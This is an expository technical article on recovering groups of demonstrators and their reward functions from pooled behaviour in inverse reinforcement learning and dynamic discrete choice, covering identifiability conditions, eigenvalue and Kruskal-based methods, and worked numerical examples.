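# Identifying a mixture of reward functions from the behaviour of many demonstrators

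## What has to be recovered, and from what data

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. An observer watches someone drive, treat patients or change jobs, assumes that the choices serve some goal, and looks for a reward function (a number for each action in each situation) under which those choices make sense. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000. Economists had already worked on it for more than a decade under the name of dynamic discrete choice, the study of people who choose among finitely many actions over time while considering future consequences. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and find that they share a mathematical framework but use it for different purposes. Economists want to predict how people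 would behave under changed conditions, such as a lower tax on new cars in Denmark, whereas engineers mostly want a reward for training a machine.

The mixture problem is to recover the groups of demonstrators, their sizes and the reward function of each group from pooled behaviour. Real records usually mix people who want different things, whereas the textbook version of the problem has a single demonstrator, or many who all want the same thing. For example, a log of car trips mixes drivers in a hurry with drivers who will go ten minutes out of their way to avoid a motorway, and doesn't record who is which. A single reward function fitted to the whole log may describe none of them.

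Ignoring the groups can lead to large errors. Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, estimated household demand for cola with up to ten hidden types of household in each of three income groups. A model without these types understated the long-run response to price by up to about 85%, and the compensation households would need for a soda tax by up to about 90%.

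### One problem, one notation

A demonstrator (IRL papers often write "expert") is a person or agent whose choices someone observes. At each step the demonstrator is in a state s, takes an action a, and moves to a next state s' with probability p(s'|s,a). There are finitely many states and actions. The reward r(s,a) is what the demonstrator gains immediately from taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, is the weight on a reward one step later; economists write it as β. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and economists call it the conditional choice probability.

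A demonstrator who simply maximised the discounted sum of rewards would, as a rule, do the same thing on every visit to the same state. People do not, so the standard model adds noise, with a temperature λ to set how much. Three equations define it:

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s'|s,a) V(s')

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, which is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. V(s) is the value of being in state s. It equals the Q of the best action plus an extra amount for having alternatives, which is at most λ log k when there are k actions. The last line is the soft-optimal policy. Better actions are more likely, every action has some chance, and the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their Q-values divided by λ. If two actions differ by 1 in Q, a demonstrator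 takes the better one 73% of the time at λ = 1, 98% at λ = 0.25, and 56% at λ = 4. A higher temperature λ therefore means a less rational demonstrator, and as λ falls to zero the demonstrator always chooses an action with the highest Q.

Economists explain the randomness in a person's choices by assuming that she always takes the best action, but that an action's value includes temporary influences the observer cannot see, such as a mood, a delay or a coupon in a pocket. IRL researchers assume instead that the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices spread out, equal to the entropy of the policy multiplied by a weight λ. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two accounts lead to the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories if λ = 1 and the hidden influences are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell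 curve) with mean zero and unit scale. Under these conditions, no record of states and actions can distinguish the two accounts, and the inference is the same under either. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' account because it is not clear why a person should care about the entropy of her own policy.

A close relative of this policy does make a difference. The Boltzmann-rational policy applies the same softmax formula to the Q-function of a perfect maximiser:

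Q_opt(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s'|s,a) maxₐ′ Q_opt(s',a')

Such a demonstrator makes mistakes now but values the future as though she will make none later. Rawat and Rust trace this model to the Bayesian IRL of Ramachandran and Amir (2007), which treats random choice as failed optimisation. The two policies differ wherever one action leads to more options than another. Suppose that a left turn leads to two equally good roads home, a right turn leads to one road just as good, and the turns are otherwise identical. A Boltzmann-rational driver turns left half the time. A soft-optimal driver counts the extra road as an advantage and turns left with odds of 2^γ to 1, or about 65% of the time when γ = 0.9. An observer who assumed that this second driver was Boltzmann-rational would wrongly conclude that she likes turning left. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification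 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier work on how far a policy determines a reward covered strictly optimal and soft-optimal demonstrators but not Boltzmann-rational ones, though the Boltzmann-rational formula is common in IRL algorithms.

### The mixture

Now let the demonstrators fall into M types. A type is an unobserved group who share one policy πₘ, and its type share αₘ is the fraction of demonstrators who belong to it. Each type has its own reward rₘ, and possibly its own temperature and discount factor. One demonstrator's trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run, then has probability

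P(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) = Σₘ αₘ ρₘ(s₀) ∏ₜ πₘ(aₜ|sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

where ρₘ is the distribution of starting states for type m. The right-hand side follows the order of events: chance picks a type according to the shares, then a starting state, and then the demonstrator and the environment take turns. Multiplying these probabilities over all demonstrators gives the likelihood of the whole data set.

The sum stands outside the product because a demonstrator's type stays the same throughout, and identifying the mixture depends on this. If the type were redrawn at random at every step, the sum would move inside the product, and the data would depend only on the average policy. Because the type is fixed, each choice a demonstrator makes is further evidence about it. Suppose two equally common types go left at a junction with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. One left turn makes the first type 80% likely,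 and three left turns make it 98.5% likely. If the transition probabilities are the same for every type, as Chen and colleagues assume, they factor out of the sum and do not affect this calculation.

Economists have used hidden types of this kind for forty years. Heckman and Singer (1984) introduced them for data on durations, such as spells of unemployment, replacing an arbitrary smooth distribution of unobserved differences with a few discrete groups. Keane and Wolpin (1997) built them into a dynamic model of young men's careers, and attributed 90% of the variance in lifetime utility to unobserved endowments that the men already had when the model begins. Part of the motive was to separate two explanations for why people repeat past choices, which Heckman had pointed out in 1981 could be confused. The earlier choice may have changed their situation, or they may have been inclined to make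 it all along. A temporary subsidy can have lasting effects only in the first case.

Machine learning researchers later developed the same construction. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes the early steps: Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) gave each trajectory its own reward under a shared prior, Babes and colleagues (2011) alternated between sorting trajectories into clusters and fitting a reward to each cluster, and Choi and Kim (2012) removed the need to set the number of clusters beforehand. The formula has changed little since. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also sums over unlabelled expert types, each with a prior probability and a set of reward weights, and adds constraints that all the experts obey.

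### Three designs for the data

How much an observer can learn about the types depends on how they collected the behavioural data, especially on how many choices they know came from the same person.

With *single unlabelled trajectories*, the observer has one run of T steps from each demonstrator and does not know which runs share a type. Economists call T the panel length. The steps within a run all come from the same type, but they depend on one another because each action helps determine the next state.

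With *grouped trajectories*, the observer has several runs and knows that one person produced them, as when an account number links a driver's trips. The runs share a type and are independent given that type. They may begin in different states and so show the same person in situations that a single run would never reach. Deleting the account numbers turns this design into the previous one, because the observer no longer knows which trips share a driver.

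With *isolated choices*, each person contributes only one decision. The mixture formula reduces to Σₘ αₘ ρₘ(s) πₘ(a|s), and if all types are equally likely to turn up in each state, the data show nothing about behaviour beyond the average policy in each state. A town where half the people always go left and half always go right produces the same data as a town where everyone tosses a coin. Observing more people would not resolve this ambiguity. That would require an assumption about how a type's choices in one state relate to its choices in another.

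This is why more people cannot replace more data per person. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) gives an example of what a second observation adds. If each of many coins is flipped twice, and the four outcomes (two heads, two tails, and the two mixed orders) each turn up about a quarter of the time, then the average probability of heads is about a half, and the average of its square, which is the frequency of two heads, is about a quarter. The variance across coins is therefore about zero, so nearly all the coins are fair, even though two flips give almost no information about any particular coin. With only one flip per coin, these coins could not be distinguished from an equal mix of two-headed and two-tailed coins.

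In general, t flips per coin fix the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ, where p is a coin's probability of heads, and they fix nothing else. Different populations can agree on all of those. Let half the people go left with probability 0.25 and the other half with probability 0.75. In a second population, let three quarters go left half the time, one eighth always and one eighth never. Three choices per person give identical data in the two cases, down to the last decimal; the fourth choice finally separates them, with 16.0% of people going left every time in the first population and 17.2% in the second. (This is a single state in which people choose over and over. When the state varies and types respond to it differently enough, three observations can suffice, as Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, show under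 conditions on the number of types.)

Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, quantify this limit. They measure error by how far probability must be moved to turn the estimated distribution of p into the true one. Using each person's observed frequency as the estimate of their p leaves an error of order 1/√t, however many people there are. Maximum likelihood reduces the error to order 1/t if there are enough people. Reducing it further requires a larger t, because adding more people does not improve on that order.

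Collecting more choices from each person also cannot make up for having too few people. A thousand choices from each of twenty people may be enough to estimate those people's policies almost exactly, but a type that makes up 5% of the population has a 36% chance of being absent from the sample. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) gives two separate requirements for its clustering method: the length of the trajectories must grow in proportion to the number of states, and there must be enough trajectories.

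### Identifiability and estimation error

The two populations above that agree on three choices per person are an example of non-identifiability. Here θ denotes everything unknown (the number of types, their shares, their rewards, and their temperatures and discount factors if these are also unknown), and P_θ is the distribution of one demonstrator's record under a given design. Then θ is identifiable if no other θ' has P_θ' = P_θ, so that unlimited data from that design would determine θ.

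"Unlimited" here means an unlimited number of demonstrators, each seen for the same fixed T. If T could also grow without limit, separating the types would be easy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if a demonstrator keeps returning to every state, the frequencies of their actions in each state converge to their policy. The problem is hard in the realistic case, where there are many people but only a few choices from each.

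Unlike estimation error, which is the gap between an estimate and the truth that comes from having a finite sample, a failure of identifiability does not shrink as the sample grows. It can also go unnoticed, because an algorithm will still return an answer, possibly one that fits the data perfectly, and a different starting point may lead it to another answer that fits just as well.

No data can determine how the types are numbered. Swapping the labels of types 1 and 2 only reorders the terms of the sum in the mixture formula, and with M types there are M! such label permutations. "Identifiable" in this field therefore means identifiable up to label permutation. The ambiguity is harmless in theory, but "type 1" in one run of an algorithm may be "type 3" in the next, so anyone who averages the estimates over runs must match the types first.

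### Three layers of inference

Getting from pooled behaviour to the reward of each type takes three steps, and each can fail for its own reasons.

The observer must first separate the types by recovering each type's share αₘ and policy πₘ from the mixture, a step that does not involve rewards.

The next step is to recover a reward from each policy, taking λ and γ as known. Cao and colleagues treat this separately from estimating the policy, and show that it has no unique solution even when the policy is known perfectly. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves the reward with n degrees of freedom, one for each state, and reward shaping makes use of these. Rawat and Rust show that if the reward is set to log π(a|s) and λ = 1, the model reproduces the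 observed behaviour exactly, whatever the demonstrator wanted.

The remaining step is to distinguish a difference in reward from a difference in rationality or patience. Doubling both the reward r and the temperature λ leaves the policy unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot fix the scale of a reward separately from the temperature. In a mixture, types with different policies can therefore have the same reward. If one type picks the better-paid of two jobs 60% of the time and another picks it 90% of the time, the second may care more about money, or both may care equally and the first may have a temperature about 5.4 times as high. Patience creates a similar ambiguity, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share one reward and differ only in how far ahead they look.

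Recovering the rewards requires every one of these steps to succeed, because the data depend on the rewards only through the policies. If two rewards give a type the same policy, they give the same mixture, and no method of separating the types can distinguish them. If two sets of shares and policies give the same mixture, the observer does not know which policies to invert. Cao and colleagues prove that, when rewards are unrestricted, every policy that gives each action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so the later steps cannot rule out any such policy as the behaviour of no reasonable agent. They can do so only if the analyst restricts the rewards in advance, for instance to weighted sums of a few known features, and the answer then depends on how accurate that restriction is.

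## Separating types when decisions are independent given the state

Suppose that people choose repeatedly between the same two options in a situation that doesn't change. In population A, half the people choose option 1 with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.3. In population B, 80% choose it with probability 0.4 and 20% with probability 0.9. An observer who records one choice from each person sees option 1 half the time in both populations. Recording two choices doesn't help, because in both populations 29% of people choose option 1 twice, 29% choose option 2 twice, and the rest choose one of each. With three choices per person, the populations differ slightly, with 18.5% of people choosing option 1 every time in A and 19.7% in B.

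The rewards behind these figures are very different. Since the situation stays the same whatever people choose, future rewards cancel out, and at temperature λ = 1 the log-odds of choosing option 1 over option 2 equal the reward of option 1 minus that of option 2. In population A, this difference is +0.85 for half the people and −0.85 for the other half. In population B, most people mildly prefer option 2 (−0.41), while a minority strongly prefers option 1 (+2.20). A majority vote would be tied in A and clearly favour option 2 in B. If rewards are comparable between people, adding them up would favour option 1 in B, by an average of 0.12 per person.

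Infinitely many populations produce the same data as A and B on two choices per person. For any number d between 0.08 and 0.5, there is one in which a share 0.04/(d² + 0.04) of the people choose option 1 with probability 0.5 − d and everyone else chooses it with probability 0.5 + 0.04/d. Population A has d = 0.2 and population B has d = 0.1.

### Why two observations are too few

Hall and Zhou (2003), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Component Distributions in a Multivariate Mixture*, studied the same problem in medicine. Doctors often evaluate diagnostic tests on patients without knowing who has the disease. If each patient takes several tests whose results are independent given disease status, the records form a mixture of two types. Hall and Zhou asked whether the records alone determine how common the disease is and how each test's results are distributed among sick and healthy patients,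 without assuming the shape of those distributions.

For tests with a yes/no result, counting equations and unknowns gives a first indication of whether the types can be identified. T observations per person give 2ᵀ − 1 independent frequencies. The unknowns are one type share and T probabilities for each of the two types, or 2T + 1 in all. There are therefore three equations for five unknowns when T = 2, and seven for seven when T = 3. Hall and Zhou prove that the count is right in both cases. Two observations leave a continuum of solutions with two free parameters, while three determine everything except the labels, provided that no two observations are independent in the population as a whole, which means that the types must behave differently on every occasion.

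Even having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee that the types can be identified. If each observation has four possible outcomes, two observations supply 15 equations for 13 unknowns, but Hall and Zhou's two free numbers remain. Apart from average behaviour on each occasion, two observations show only how behaviour on one occasion varies with behaviour on the other. With two types, this covariation is the product of two patterns, one for each occasion. Each pattern gives the direction in which the types differ on that occasion, but not how far apart they are or what share of demonstrators belongs to each type.

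Hall and Zhou's theorem compares only populations of two types, so it is consistent with the previous section's example, in which a population of two types and a population of three agreed on three choices. Hall and Zhou saw no straightforward extension to more types. Hall, Neeman and colleagues (2005), in *Nonparametric inference in multivariate mixtures*, later showed that for any number of types, some number of observations per person is enough. Their upper bound on that number grows like 6M ln M for M types, or roughly 140 choices per person for ten types, and they thought it far from the true minimum.

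### Using states that vary

Unlike Hall and Zhou's patients, a demonstrator has a state, and Kasahara and Shimotsu showed that variation in the state can replace many repeated observations. For example, an observer who sees the same person at a quiet junction and then at a busy one learns how that person responds to traffic. Types may differ in this response even if they behave alike on average.

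The working-paper version, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, sets out the assumptions of the simplest case:

- The probability of an action depends on the current state and the type, and not on the previous action.
- From every state, and after every action, every state has a positive probability of coming next.
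- The transition probabilities are the same for all types.

The last assumption lets the observer estimate the transition probabilities p(s'|s,a) directly, by counting what followed each action in each state, without knowing anyone's type. The observer can then divide them out of the frequency of each trajectory:

P̃(s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T) = P(s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T) / ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) = Σₘ αₘ ρₘ(s₁) ∏ₜ πₘ(aₜ|sₜ)

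The division removes the effect of earlier actions on later states. Suppose that 5% of all drivers start at junction 1, turn left, arrive at junction 2 and turn left again. Suppose also that a fifth of those who turn left at junction 1 arrive at junction 2. Dividing 0.05 by 0.2 gives 0.25, the frequency the observer would have seen if an experimenter had placed everyone at junction 2 for the second choice. After the division, choices in different periods are independent given the type, as Hall and Zhou's test results are, and the observer can in effect set the state for each choice. The reachability assumption prevents division by zero.

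### The eigenvalue method

With three observations per person, and two actions called 0 and 1, the rest is matrix algebra. Choose M − 1 states ξ₁, …, ξ_{M−1} and build an M × M matrix L with one row per type. Row m is

(1, πₘ(1|ξ₁), …, πₘ(1|ξ_{M−1}))

so that L holds each type's probability of action 1 in the chosen states, after an initial column of ones. Let V be the diagonal matrix of the type shares αₘ (here V has nothing to do with the value function). Neither matrix is observable, but their combination

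P = L′VL

is. Its top-left entry is 1. The other entries of the first row and first column are average probabilities of action 1 in each chosen state. Each remaining entry is an adjusted frequency with which people take action 1 in one chosen state in the second period and in another, or the same one, in the third.

Next, compute the same table only for people who began in some state k and took action 1 there. Among them type m has weight αₘdₘ instead of αₘ, where dₘ = ρₘ(k)πₘ(1|k) is the probability that a member of the type starts in k and takes action 1. With D_k as the diagonal matrix of the dₘ, the second table is

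P_k = L′D_kVL

Multiplying by the inverse of the first table removes the shares, because diagonal matrices can change places in a product:

P⁻¹P_k = L⁻¹D_kL

The left-hand side comes entirely from data, and the right-hand side has the form of an eigenvalue decomposition. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor of stretching or shrinking. The eigenvalues of P⁻¹P_k are the dₘ, one for each type, and its eigenvectors are the columns of L⁻¹, each known up to scale. The column of ones in L fixes the scales. With L known, V = (L′)⁻¹PL⁻¹ gives the type shares. Each type's behaviour in any other state then follows from linear equations, so a single set of M − 1 suitable states is enough to recover whole policies.

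The opening example is small enough to work through. There is only one state, so k and ξ₁ are the same and dₘ is simply the probability of option 1. For population A the observer has (rows separated by semicolons)

P = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.29]

P_k = [0.5, 0.29; 0.29, 0.185]

P⁻¹P_k = [0, −0.21; 1, 1]

The eigenvalues solve x² − x + 0.21 = 0, which gives 0.7 and 0.3. In population B the matrix P is the same, because it contains only one- and two-choice frequencies. The bottom-right entry of P_k rises from 0.185 to 0.197, the equation becomes x² − 1.3x + 0.36 = 0, and the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.4. An error of 0.012 in one frequency would therefore make one population look like the other, so the method can need a lot of data even when it works in principle.

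### What the conditions mean

P is invertible only if every type has a positive share and L is invertible. With two types, L can be inverted as long as they behave differently in some chosen state. With three types and two chosen states, each type is a point on a plane whose coordinates are its probabilities of choosing action 1 in the two states, and L is invertible only if the three points do not lie on a line. Types at (0.8, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5) fail this condition although they are distinct, because the third behaves in each state like an even mixture of the other two.

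Types with choice probabilities (0.2, 0.3), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.8) in the two states also fail, though all three differ. Moving to the other state raises every type's probability by 0.1, so a choice made there gives no information about the type beyond what a choice in the original state would give. This is why Kasahara and Shimotsu require the state to change behaviour by different amounts in different types.

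A soft-optimal model often only barely meets this condition. Suppose the log-odds of action 1 are −1, 0 and 1 for three types in one state, and another state adds 1 to the log-odds of each. The three types' probabilities of action 1 in the two states are then about (0.27, 0.50), (0.50, 0.73) and (0.73, 0.88). These points are not on a line, because the softmax curve flattens towards its ends, but they nearly are, so small errors in the data would greatly affect the answer. Hall and Zhou's simulations show a similar difficulty with types that are close together. Doubling the sample from 500 to 1,000 hardly improved their nonparametric estimates.

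The eigenvalues must also be distinct. If two types have the same dₘ, selecting people by their first choice does not change the balance between those types, and the eigenvectors do not separate them. Since dₘ is a product, this can happen by coincidence. For example, a type that starts in state k half the time and then takes action 1 with probability 0.4 has the same dₘ as a type that starts there a quarter of the time and takes action 1 with probability 0.8. Using a different k will usually give the two types different values of dₘ.

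An observer who knows M can check both conditions. If P is invertible then so is L, and the eigenvalues are there to compare. (Finding M is a separate problem.)

Kasahara and Shimotsu also cover policies that change over time, for example because workers approach retirement. The second and third periods then have different matrices, L₂ and L₃, and the first table becomes L₂′VL₃. The shares and L₂ cancel from P⁻¹P_k as before, leaving L₃⁻¹D_kL₃, so three periods are still enough if both matrices are invertible. However, the observer can no longer pool periods.

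### How many types a given panel can separate

With three observations and two actions, every column of L is a linear combination of the column of ones and one column for each state. If there are |X| states, the method can therefore separate at most |X| + 1 types.

Longer panels raise the limit because the observer can combine periods. With five observations, the observer again uses the first to select people, but the second and third together replace the old second observation, and the fourth and fifth replace the old third. The columns of L can then include products such as πₘ(1|ξ₁)πₘ(1|ξ₂), the probability that a member of type m takes action 1 in both states. With two states, L has a column of ones, two columns of single probabilities and three columns of products (the square of each probability and the product of the two). These six columns allow up to six types, compared with three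 types from three observations.

If the state never changes, the only available columns are 1, p, p² and so on, where p is a type's probability of action 1. Each additional type then costs two more observations, and M types require T ≥ 2M − 1. Here counting is a reliable guide, since there are M probabilities and M − 1 free shares to find, and each further choice per person supplies one new number. For an odd T the number of columns is the binomial coefficient of |X| + u over u, with u = (T − 1)/2:

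| Number of states | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 21 | 56 |
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 286 |

These are upper limits, which a panel reaches only if the types respond to the states differently enough to make all the columns independent. That is hard to imagine with 66 types and realistic data. Still, according to the table, an applied study with a handful of types needs only three to five decisions per person, far fewer than 6M ln M.

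Kasahara and Shimotsu (2015), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Econometric Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, recall that pessimism about identifying these mixtures was common among economists until recently. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, had shown that the data do not determine the unobserved types in a model with two periods and one absorbing state (a state, such as retirement, that nobody leaves after entering).

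Both features of the model make identification harder. Suppose option 1 in the opening example is staying in work and option 2 is retiring for good. In both populations A and B, 50% retire in the first period, 21% retire in the second, and 29% are still working. A third period would distinguish the populations, but only because each person's probability of staying is constant. If the probabilities can change from period to period, T periods give only T numbers (the share retiring in each), while a model with two types has 2T + 1 unknowns. A longer panel widens this gap. Kasahara and Shimotsu's theorem does not cover this situation, because it requires three periods and does not allow absorbing states.

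Magnac and Thesmar remarked that unobserved types make rewards harder to identify than they are for a single demonstrator. Kasahara and Shimotsu answer that separating the types first removes this extra difficulty. The remaining ambiguity is the same as when inferring a reward from any single policy.

### Robots and gridworlds

Typical IRL environments satisfy two of the three assumptions almost by construction. A soft-optimal policy depends only on the current state, and demonstrators who all steer the same robot arm face the same dynamics.

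The reachability assumption often fails. In a gridworld, the standard test environment in which an agent moves between neighbouring squares, an agent in the middle of a 10 × 10 grid can be in at most five of the 100 squares after one step, counting the one it is in. A robot arm also cannot move to a distant position in one step. Economic data often have the same problem in a milder form. The mileage of a bus engine rises a little every month and resets to zero when the company replaces the engine, so most pairs of mileages never occur in consecutive months.

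Kasahara and Shimotsu discuss limited transitions in section 3.3 of their 2009 article. A sequence of states that never occurs supplies no equation, so identification is harder when fewer sequences are possible. Identification requires a starting state and enough later states for all the combinations in P and P_k to occur, whichever action people take, but not every state has to be able to follow every other. A group of states among which people move at random can be enough, and the observer can then extend the analysis to the states that people reach from this group.

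Deterministic dynamics usually fail even this weaker requirement. If moving left and moving right from a square always lead to different squares, the observer cannot compare people who took different actions and then faced the same choice, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

When parts of an environment are cut off from each other, the demonstrations may not contain enough information for any method to identify the types. Suppose there are two rooms with no door between them, and each demonstrator starts in one of the rooms, whatever their type, and stays there. In room one, half the people go left with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2; in room two, half go left with probability 0.7 and half with probability 0.3. The type that goes left with probability 0.8 in room one could go left with probability either 0.7 or 0.3 in room two. Longer runs would not show which,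 because nobody is ever in both rooms. Each type's policy for the whole environment, and hence its reward, depends on the answer.

### Three trajectories as three views

Grouped trajectories offer a way round the reachability assumption. With three runs per demonstrator, each whole run can count as one observation.

The tool for this is a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 about three-way tables. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, turned it into a general method for hidden types. Suppose that the observer has three views of each person, where a view is anything observable with finitely many outcomes, and that the views are independent given the type. For each view, write down a matrix with one row per type that gives the probability of every outcome. The Kruskal rank of the matrix is the largest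 number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If the ranks of the three matrices satisfy

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2M + 2

and every type has a positive share, then the shares and all three matrices are identifiable up to label permutation.

For two types the condition is 2 + 2 + 2 ≥ 6, so the types must differ in every view, as in Hall and Zhou's theorem. With more types, one view can be much weaker than the others. If two views have full rank M, the third needs a Kruskal rank of only 2, which means that no two types may look identical in it. The eigenvalue method likewise needs two informative periods and a third in which the types only have to differ. In their slides *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models*, Kasahara and Shimotsu compare the approaches and note that Kruskal's proof does not show how to compute the answer, whereas the eigenvalue argument does.

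Now let each view be a complete trajectory τ, with all its states and actions. The probability of three runs by one demonstrator is

P(τ₁, τ₂, τ₃) = Σₘ αₘ qₘ(τ₁) qₘ(τ₂) qₘ(τ₃)

where qₘ(τ) is the probability that a member of type m produces τ. This is exactly the form that Kruskal's theorem covers. The same matrix appears in all three places, with the distributions qₘ as its rows, so the condition becomes 3I ≥ 2M + 2, and it holds for any M ≥ 2 if the rows are linearly independent. Allman and colleagues do not discuss demonstrations or rewards; the application to whole trajectories is a derivation from their theorem, though a short one.

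It places no restriction on what happens inside a run. The dynamics may be deterministic, states may be unreachable from one another, and the transition probabilities may even differ between types, because qₘ includes all of this. Once qₘ is known, dividing the probability that a member of the type visits s and takes action a there by the probability of visiting s gives the policy πₘ(a|s). A soft-optimal demonstrator gives every action some chance, so this recovers the policy in every state that the runs are long enough to reach from their starting points. For two types, three runs per demonstrator are enough whenever the two policies differ in at least one state that both types can reach. If runs start in either of the two rooms at random, some people will appear in both, which makes it possible to tell who is who.

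With three or more types, linear independence can fail. For example, a third type might toss a coin before each trip and then drive either like the hurried type or like the motorway-avoiding type. Their qₘ is the average of the other two, so three runs per person don't satisfy the condition, however many people are observed. More runs per person may satisfy it. Allman and colleagues extend the theorem to larger numbers of observations by sorting them into three groups and treating each group as one view, so six trips can serve as three views of two trips each. Pairs of trips distinguish the coin-tossers because they sometimes drive like one type and then like the other within a pair, which the consistent types rarely do.

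The same grouping shows that, with M types, 2⌈log₂ M⌉ + 1 yes/no observations are enough for almost all parameter values. Allman and colleagues call this generic identifiability. The exceptions have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random have zero probability of being one. For three types the formula gives five observations, and four can be too few. Four yes/no observations give 15 equations for 14 unknowns, but Leo Goodman found that infinitely many solutions still fit.

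A result that holds for "almost all" parameter values may not hold for demonstrators. For four types, the formula also gives five observations, but the table above requires seven if the state never changes. The numbers differ because the formula lets each type have a different probability on each occasion, whereas a person who repeats the same decision under a fixed policy has the same probability every time. Such people lie in the exceptional set. Models of behaviour often impose this kind of structure, and a generic result does not by itself cover those cases.

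The derivation also requires a demonstrator's type to stay fixed from run to run. Some recent IRL models allow it to change. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) estimates a sequence of hidden intentions along each trajectory, each with its own reward function, and *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assigns an intention to every step. If people do change their aims like this, three runs by one person can't be treated as three observations of the same type. Allman and colleagues show that when hidden states change over time, 2M − 1 consecutive yes/no observations generically suffice to identify a model with M hidden states. However, their observations depend only on the hidden state, whereas a demonstrator's action also depends on where they are.

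Independence given the type is the assumption more likely to fail. It fails when someone learns the route on the first trip and drives it better on the second, or makes all three trips on the same rainy day. It also fails when members of the same type differ in lasting ways. If some hurried drivers are always more hurried than others, one fast trip predicts another even when the type is known. Hall and Zhou construct examples with such differences in which no number of observations per person determines the types' distributions. An analyst can split the hurried drivers into narrower types until the differences within each are negligible, but every additional type makes the rank condition harder to meet.

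## Separating types when behaviour depends on the previous step

Suppose half the commuters in one city take the train on 80% of days and the other half on 20% of days, and nobody's choice depends on what they did the day before. In a second city, all commuters are alike. Half take the train on any given day, and each repeats yesterday's choice with probability 0.68. In a two-day record from either city, 34% of people take the train twice, 34% drive twice, and 16% switch in each direction.

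The rewards behind the two records have little in common. At temperature λ = 1, the first city consists of people who value the train 1.39 more than the car and people who value it 1.39 less. In the second city, everyone values the train and the car equally, but each switch between them reduces a person's reward by 0.75.

A third day of records distinguishes these two cities. In the city without habits, the order of a person's choices doesn't affect how common a pattern is, so train–train–car and train–car–train each make up 8.0% of records. In the city with habits, the first pattern makes up 10.9% and the second 5.1%, because the second requires two switches instead of one. But this comparison works only because each city has a single cause of repetition. A population may contain several types, each with its own habits, and the observer then has to recover the types and their habits together.

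### Why the earlier method fails

The method for independent decisions divides the frequency of each trajectory by the transition probabilities, leaving choices that are independent given the type. If today's choice depends on yesterday's, consecutive choices remain dependent after the division. Including yesterday's choice in today's state doesn't help, because it breaks the assumption that every state can follow every action. For example, someone who took the train yesterday can't be in the state "drove yesterday" today.

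Another problem arises if the dynamics differ between types. If careful drivers wear out their engines more slowly, p(s'|s,a) differs between careful and careless drivers, so there is no single transition probability to divide by. Counting what followed each action would only give the observer an average over both types.

Both difficulties fit into one model. Combine the state and action of one period into a single variable x = (s,a), which can take r values, and let kₘ(x,y) be the probability that a member of type m goes from x to y in one step. A sequence then has probability

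P(x₁, …, x_T) = Σₘ αₘ ρₘ(x₁) ∏ₜ kₘ(xₜ,xₜ₊₁)

where ρₘ is now the distribution of the first state and action together. Each type follows its own Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the present one. Once the observer knows kₘ, the policy follows by conditioning: divide the probability of moving to state s' and taking action a' there by the total probability of moving to s'. If the previous action matters, the policy and the reward must include it too.

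### Returning to one state

Kasahara and Shimotsu treat this model in Proposition 6 of their 2009 article. They choose one combined state x as an anchor and look only at people who are in x in periods 1, 3 and 5. A Markov chain has no memory beyond its present position, so what such a person does between two visits to x is independent, given the type, of what they do between the next two. The frequencies factor accordingly:

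P(x, y, x, z, x, w) = Σₘ αₘ ρₘ(x) · [kₘ(x,y)kₘ(y,x)] · [kₘ(x,z)kₘ(z,x)] · kₘ(x,w)

The brackets contain the probabilities of two round trips from x, one through y and one through z. The last factor is the probability of a single step away from x. The product has the same form as three independent observations, so the eigenvalue method applies, with round trips in place of choices. The method needs six periods, or nine if behaviour depends on the last two steps, because the observer must then hold two neighbouring periods at the anchor each time.

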